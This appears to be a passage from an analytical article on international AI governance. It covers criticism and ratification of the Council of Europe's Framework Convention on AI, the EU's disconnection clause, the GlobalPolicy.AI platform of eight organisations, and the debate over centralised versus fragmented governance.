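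In early 2024, dozens of civil society organisations urged the negotiators not to exempt companies, which develop most AI systems. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised the near-final text as so general and declaratory that countries would apply it differently, and regretted that it contained no firm prohibitions. Instead of the bans CAHAI had considered, the text required each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium.

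Defenders of the treaty replied that no party can ignore private companies altogether. That is correct, but Ukraine's declaration shows how little a party must commit to at the start. Their other argument, that governments with very different legal systems could agree only on general principles, is more persuasive, because a detailed treaty without the United States, Canada and Japan would have added little to the AI Act, at least for EU countries.

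General wording also made the treaty easier to reconcile with EU law, because the treaty has few specific requirements that could be stricter than the AI Act. Where the Act is stricter, the two do not conflict, because the treaty expressly allows parties to give people wider protection.

Article 27 adds a more direct safeguard, which lawyers call a disconnection clause. EU member states that are parties to the treaty apply EU rules in their dealings with each other, as long as they respect the treaty's object and purpose and apply the treaty fully in their dealings with other parties. For example, the AI Act would come first in a matter between Germany and France, while the treaty would apply in full between Germany and Switzerland. Without this clause, EU members might have had to apply two sets of rules to each other, though such clauses can look like a privilege for one group of states.

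The clause has little effect for now, because no EU member state has signed the treaty in its own name. The EU joined alone, and the agreements the EU concludes are binding on its members under EU law. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, under the Commission's proposal for joining, the EU would implement the treaty exclusively through EU law.

The draft decision of the Council of the European Union (2025) on joining the treaty relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market. The EU therefore used its market powers to join a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is a curious outcome given Luciani's division of labour.

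### The treaty's status in December 2026

The EU signed the Framework Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen welcomed it, saying "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global" (Eunews). In early 2026 two committees of the European Parliament recommended that the EU join, and they considered the treaty compatible with the AI Act (Szczepanski, *Council of Europe AI Convention*, 2026). Parliament gave its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of the EU took the final decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

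The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures in September and described the EU as the first party. The signatories are the EU and 20 states, five of them outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A Council of Europe leaflet says the signatories include all G7 members, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed.

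The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of more than three months. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed only the EU's ratification, so the treaty could not take effect before February 2027 even if four more had followed immediately.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. Unless the EU authorises its own members to join separately, Germany, Belgium and Slovenia, which helped to lead CAHAI, cannot be among those three, and the ratifications will have to come from members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

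## The GlobalPolicy.AI joint platform

GlobalPolicy.AI is a website that eight international bodies launched in September 2021 to present their work on AI in one place. The name also refers to a group of officials from those bodies who meet to exchange news. Members of CAHAI's Consultation and Outreach Group saw a test version of the site on 22 June 2021, at a meeting where Claudia Luciani reported on the latest exchanges with the EU. According to the Council of Europe's minutes, she called the site "a concrete example of the synergies" that her organisation was always trying to achieve.

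### Origins and launch

In June the plan was to launch the site on 15 September at an event of Slovenia's presidency of the Council of the EU. The partners launched it a day earlier, probably at a conference on AI that Slovenia and the European Commission held at Brdo pri Kranju on 14 and 15 September. The Slovenian government's *Slovenia and EU on the path to the safe use of AI* (2021) presents the conference as the first official event on the Commission's AI proposals.

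When the OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020, Slovenia called for closer links with the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the UN, according to the Slovenian government's *Slovenia welcomes the launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory* (2020). One of Slovenia's representatives was Gregor Strojin, who chaired CAHAI. Slovenia is therefore a plausible sponsor of the joint website, though it is unclear who first proposed it.

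### The eight partners

| Partner | Seat at CAHAI | Known part in the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Parent organisation | Showed the test version, co-organised a public session in December 2021, hosted the March 2024 meeting |
| European Commission | Yes | Co-organised the December 2021 session |
| FRA | Yes | Co-organised the December 2021 session; an earlier session took place at its own forum |
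| OECD | Yes | Supplied news and information about its AI work, co-organised the December 2021 session |
| UNESCO | Yes | Co-organised the December 2021 session |
| United Nations | Through its human rights office | Belonged to the group in 2024 through the Secretary-General's technology envoy |
| Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) | No | Announced the launch |
| World Bank Group | No | Listed as a partner |

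Two of the eight partners are EU bodies and three belong to the UN system, so not all eight were separate from one another. The two development banks were the main addition to the group that already met at CAHAI. They lend to governments in poorer countries, and few of these governments had any part in writing the OECD's principles or the Council of Europe's treaty.

Only the OECD described its own contribution in any detail. In *GlobalPolicy.AI unites the work of eight international organisations on artificial intelligence*, it promised live news about its efforts to put its AI principles into practice, and updates on its expert network and observatory. The launch announcements by the Council of Europe (2021) and the IDB are almost identical in wording to FRA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), so the partners probably agreed on a common text. That text lists the partners without assigning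 any of them a task.

None of these announcements names an operator, a secretariat or a budget. It is unclear who paid for the site, but there is better evidence about who built it. The programme of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, advertised a panel of officials who had "worked hands-on to develop" the platform (IGF, 2021). The five speakers came from the OECD, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the Commission and FRA. At least two already had demanding jobs. Karine Perset ran the OECD's observatory, and Irina Orssich headed the Commission's AI policy section. The platform seems to have been a side project of people who knew each other's work, with no staff of its own.

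### The public portal

The partners advertised the site as a "one-stop shop" for data, research findings and good practices in AI policy. It brought together the eight bodies' projects, research and reports for policymakers and the wider public. The OECD said the partners built it because so many organisations work on AI that policymakers may find it hard to keep up with all the programmes and guidance.

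The OECD already had a website for AI policy, OECD.AI, and regarded GlobalPolicy.AI as a complement to it. OECD.AI mainly collects information on what governments do, such as how Canada regulates AI. GlobalPolicy.AI covered the work of international organisations, so an official could use it to find out whether UNESCO and the Council of Europe were working on the same problem.

That distinction has since blurred. OECD.AI's policy database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, including initiatives by other international bodies. One entry, the OECD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), describes a UN forum. A national contact point added it in May 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it four days later. Having particular people responsible for keeping entries current gives OECD.AI an advantage over a shared website. OECD.AI also offers tools that GlobalPolicy.AI's launch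 announcements did not mention, such as a monitor of AI incidents and an index of countries' progress in implementing the OECD's recommendation on AI.

### The group of officials

According to Digital Watch's *Intergovernmental organisations launch globalpolicy.AI platform on AI governance*, the platform was meant to help the eight organisations cooperate with each other as well as to provide information. At first they cooperated mostly through public events. In October 2021 the partners discussed the website at FRA's Fundamental Rights Forum, in a session billed as defending "trustworthy, rights-based" AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Fundamental Rights Forum 2021* (2021).

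Soon afterwards, Michael O'Flaherty, then FRA's director, said of the portal that by joining forces the organisations were "speaking with one voice" in calling for a rights-based approach to AI (Global Campus of Human Rights, *Interview with Michael O’Flaherty, Director of the EU Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA)*, 2021). They did agree on that general approach, but not on particular rules, such as those for emotion recognition software.

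The Internet Governance Forum session followed on 9 December 2021, a week after CAHAI's last plenary. It had an hour for an introduction to the platform, a panel and audience questions. Zoltán Turbék, co-chair of CAHAI's Policy Development Group, was the online moderator. A Council of Europe leaflet announced that the discussion would be more practical than the one in October and would cover tools such as frameworks for making AI systems fair. In June, Patrick Penninckx, head of the Council of Europe's information society department, had suggested using the forum to consult people about CAHAI's work.

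By 2024 a working group was also meeting in private. The Council of Europe's AI unit hosted its "latest meeting" in Paris on 4 March 2024, with some people attending online (Council of Europe, 2024). Each organisation described its current AI work. Louise Riondel, co-secretary of CAI, gave an update on the treaty negotiations and described CAI's method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. The Council of Europe counted the group's regular meetings as part of CAI's external coordination, so a channel that began under CAHAI was still in use more than two years after CAHAI ended.

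The meeting took place a week before CAI's final round of negotiations, so a representative of the OECD or the World Bank could learn what the treaty was likely to contain but had very little time to get a clause changed. The OECD, UNESCO and the EU could also follow the negotiations directly.

### The platform since March 2024

The Paris meeting is the latest with an easily found public record. In its *Overview of the cooperation between the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights*, which covers 2023, FRA expected to keep working with the Council of Europe on AI "through platforms like CAI and globalpolicy.ai". No report of a meeting, a new member or a joint publication is readily available for 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the website. The group may have carried on, since it seldom publicised its meetings.

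In 2021 the OECD hoped to bring in "key players from all sectors", but in March 2024 the members were still the original eight. The group also does not appear to have issued a joint position on any question of AI law, beyond the general support for trustworthy AI in its launch text.

The partners remained in contact by other routes. FRA attended a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-based group of governments, in December 2024, according to its *OECD Global Partnership on AI plenary*. FRA also reports that it joined CAI's plenary online in November 2025. Within the UN system, UNESCO and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, jointly lead an inter-agency working group on AI with more than 50 member bodies. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to draw on this group, whereas GlobalPolicy.AI never had a role in such a resolution. Officials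 who already attended these other meetings may not have needed another forum.

### Overlap and conflict between norms

Impact assessments are a good test of what the platform could do. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, governments should introduce ethical impact assessments of AI, and UNESCO published a tool for them in 2023. CAI developed its own method, based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act provides for a third kind, which covers fundamental rights. A city that uses AI to decide on welfare benefits might have reason to carry out all three.

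The city's officials could learn from a shared website that the three assessments exist, but not whether completing one would satisfy the others, because someone with authority over the AI Act would have to decide whether UNESCO's form was good enough. The partners' descriptions of the group mention no such power, or any procedure for pointing out a conflict. The group's members came from secretariats and EU agencies, while governments controlled the wording of UNESCO's Recommendation and the treaty.

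Early information can still prevent conflicts, because drafters who know what another organisation is planning can choose compatible wording. This is the best argument for GlobalPolicy.AI, but the site probably opened too late to help CAHAI much. By then, the AI Act proposal was five months old, UNESCO's text was two months from adoption, and CAHAI had less than three months left.

FRA and the Council of Europe built a more useful information service on FRA's website, a database of human rights findings from the Council of Europe, the UN and the EU. Since 2023 it has had a search engine covering nine Council of Europe sources. The heads of the two organisations agreed on their cooperation in an exchange of letters, and the European Commission uses the database for its annual report on the rule of law. The database therefore has an owner and at least one regular user with a deadline. Since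 2011 the two organisations have also written joint handbooks that explain EU and Council of Europe law together. A similar handbook on AI would have helped the welfare office more than a collection of links.

The OECD has begun similar work on its own. Its *Bridging frameworks* examines where EU rules overlap with and diverge from a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. Such a comparison cannot remove contradictions either, but it shows companies and governments where to look for them.

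### One central body or many overlapping ones

Whether a loose arrangement like GlobalPolicy.AI is enough depends on how AI should be governed internationally, which is disputed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. The alternative is a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them.

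In their account, a central body can have more political power than a scattered group of institutions, and it is more efficient because governments have fewer meetings to attend and fewer texts to compare. Efficiency matters most to small states, which cannot send experts to Strasbourg, Paris, Brussels and Geneva. A central body might also limit forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever organisation is most likely to give the answer it wants.

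A large institution, however, can be slow and hard to reform. The 1947 trade talks among 23 countries took a few months, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, involved over 120 countries and took more than seven years. A central body also has trouble combining strict rules with wide membership, since strict rules drive reluctant states away. Forum shopping can even be useful, because it let governments that wanted binding rules on AI pursue them at the Council of Europe when the OECD and UNESCO were offering only soft law.

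Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended watching whether institutions would organise themselves. GlobalPolicy.AI is a small example of institutions doing so, because eight of them set it up without a treaty or an order from a higher authority. But they organised only their information, which does not discourage forum shopping and may make it slightly easier by listing the forums together.

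Separate institutions can resolve more serious problems. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many manufacturers of refrigerants switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then listed them among the gases countries should cut. Governments resolved the conflict in 2016 by amending the Montreal Protocol, without a central environmental authority to compel them. This took 19 years and required a treaty change, which a group of officials exchanging news cannot make.

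Some proposals do not choose strictly between one body and many. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for a global AI agency but values informal forums such as OECD.AI in the early stages because they are flexible. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) divides the work among four possible institutions, which would build expert consensus, set and support standards, spread access to the technology and carry out safety research. On this view, the eight partners could continue their research separately, and a common authority is most justified where organisations write rules for the same people.

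The number of institutions has grown. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places the new organisation, which China proposed in July 2025, among many that already overlap. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) describes the landscape as increasingly fragmented and examines newer attempts to map it, five years after GlobalPolicy.AI launched to help people navigate it. Many governments are still absent from most of these bodies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important collaborations.

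The UN has responded with a forum that every country can join. A UN expert body warned in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that poor coordination could produce "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes", but it did not recommend a new agency with enforcement powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the support of all member states (UN News, 2025). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Its programme included a "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the various discussions complement each other, much like what GlobalPolicy.AI's members did in Paris.

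The Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The Framework Convention has far fewer signatories and fairly general obligations, while the AI Act has detailed obligations in states that already share a legislature and a court. Cihon, Maas and Kemp described this trade-off between membership and strictness.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues for going further, with a UN platform that could set standards and oversee whether states comply. Unlike GlobalPolicy.AI, such a platform could settle conflicts between norms. But its authority would come from instruments such as international conventions, which states could decline to ratify.
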